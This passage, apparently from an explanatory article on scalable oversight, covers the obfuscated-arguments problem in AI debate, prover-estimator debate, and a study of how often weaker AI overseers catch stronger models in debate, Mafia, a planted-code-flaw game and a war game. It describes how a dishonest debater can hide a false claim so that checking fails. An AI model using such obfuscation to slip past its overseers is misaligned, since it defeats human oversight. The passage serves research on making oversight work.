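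This works only if B can tell which claim is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives an example, involving prime numbers, of how A can prevent that. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two 300-digit primes, and A claims that it is prime. A divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. B knows that A is wrong, because fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But B can't find the factors, so B doesn't know which range to challenge. If B guesses, B will usually be wrong in the first round, and would have to guess correctly in hundreds more.

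A may not know where the false claim is either, which makes the problem worse, because nobody can catch A hiding something A doesn't know. B can't just tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest B could say the same about a sound argument, and a judge who can't run the tests couldn't tell the two situations apart. This is known as the problem of obfuscated arguments. Checking an argument is usually easier than producing it, but here A can produce the false argument with little work, while refuting it would take B more work than any computer can do.

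*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* addresses this problem by no longer asking B to locate the flaw. A, now called the prover, still splits the question into claims. B, now called the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true. The prover can then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

In the example, B could give each of the ten claims a 90 per cent chance of being true. Together, these estimates imply that about one of the ten is false, which is enough reason to doubt the whole argument. A can't successfully challenge the estimates without knowing which range contains the factor. If the argument were sound and B gave the same estimates dishonestly, A could pick any range, say that 90 per cent is too low, and defend the claim in the next round. An honest B therefore needs to be only about as well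 informed as A, and doesn't have to solve a problem that neither can solve.

A mathematical proof supports this scheme, but it requires the answer to be stable, which roughly means that small errors in B's estimates don't change the overall result. Some real arguments aren't stable. For example, a proof with a thousand steps fails if one step is wrong, even when every step seems 99.9 per cent certain. The scheme also assumes that a person can reliably judge the small claims at the end, and that models trained this way will learn to play as its proof requires.

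### As the gap widens

Most of the experiments with people tested a single gap in ability between the judge and the model. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) varied this gap by using AI models as both the overseer and the system being overseen. Engels and colleagues treated oversight as a contest, gave the models Elo ratings for general ability, and estimated in four games how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a stronger system.

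At a gap of 400 points, the overseer succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in debate. It succeeded much less often in the other three games: 13.5 per cent of the time in Mafia (a party game in which players work out who is lying), 10.0 per cent in a game about flaws planted in code, and 9.4 per cent in a war game. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9 per cent, so the overseer did little better than that in these three games. The estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which each model supervises one slightly stronger, and they fall further as the system gets stronger.

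Debate may do better because the overseer only has to judge an argument between two strong models, while in the code game it has to find the flaw itself. But results from AI judges may not apply to people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate helped human judges but gave mixed results with AI judges, and in Shi and colleagues' study, people and models made different mistakes. Nobody has yet tested the same people against a series of increasingly capable models to measure how quickly they get worse at spotting errors. Such a test would need tasks with known answers that the strongest model still sometimes gets wrong, and such tasks are becoming harder to find.
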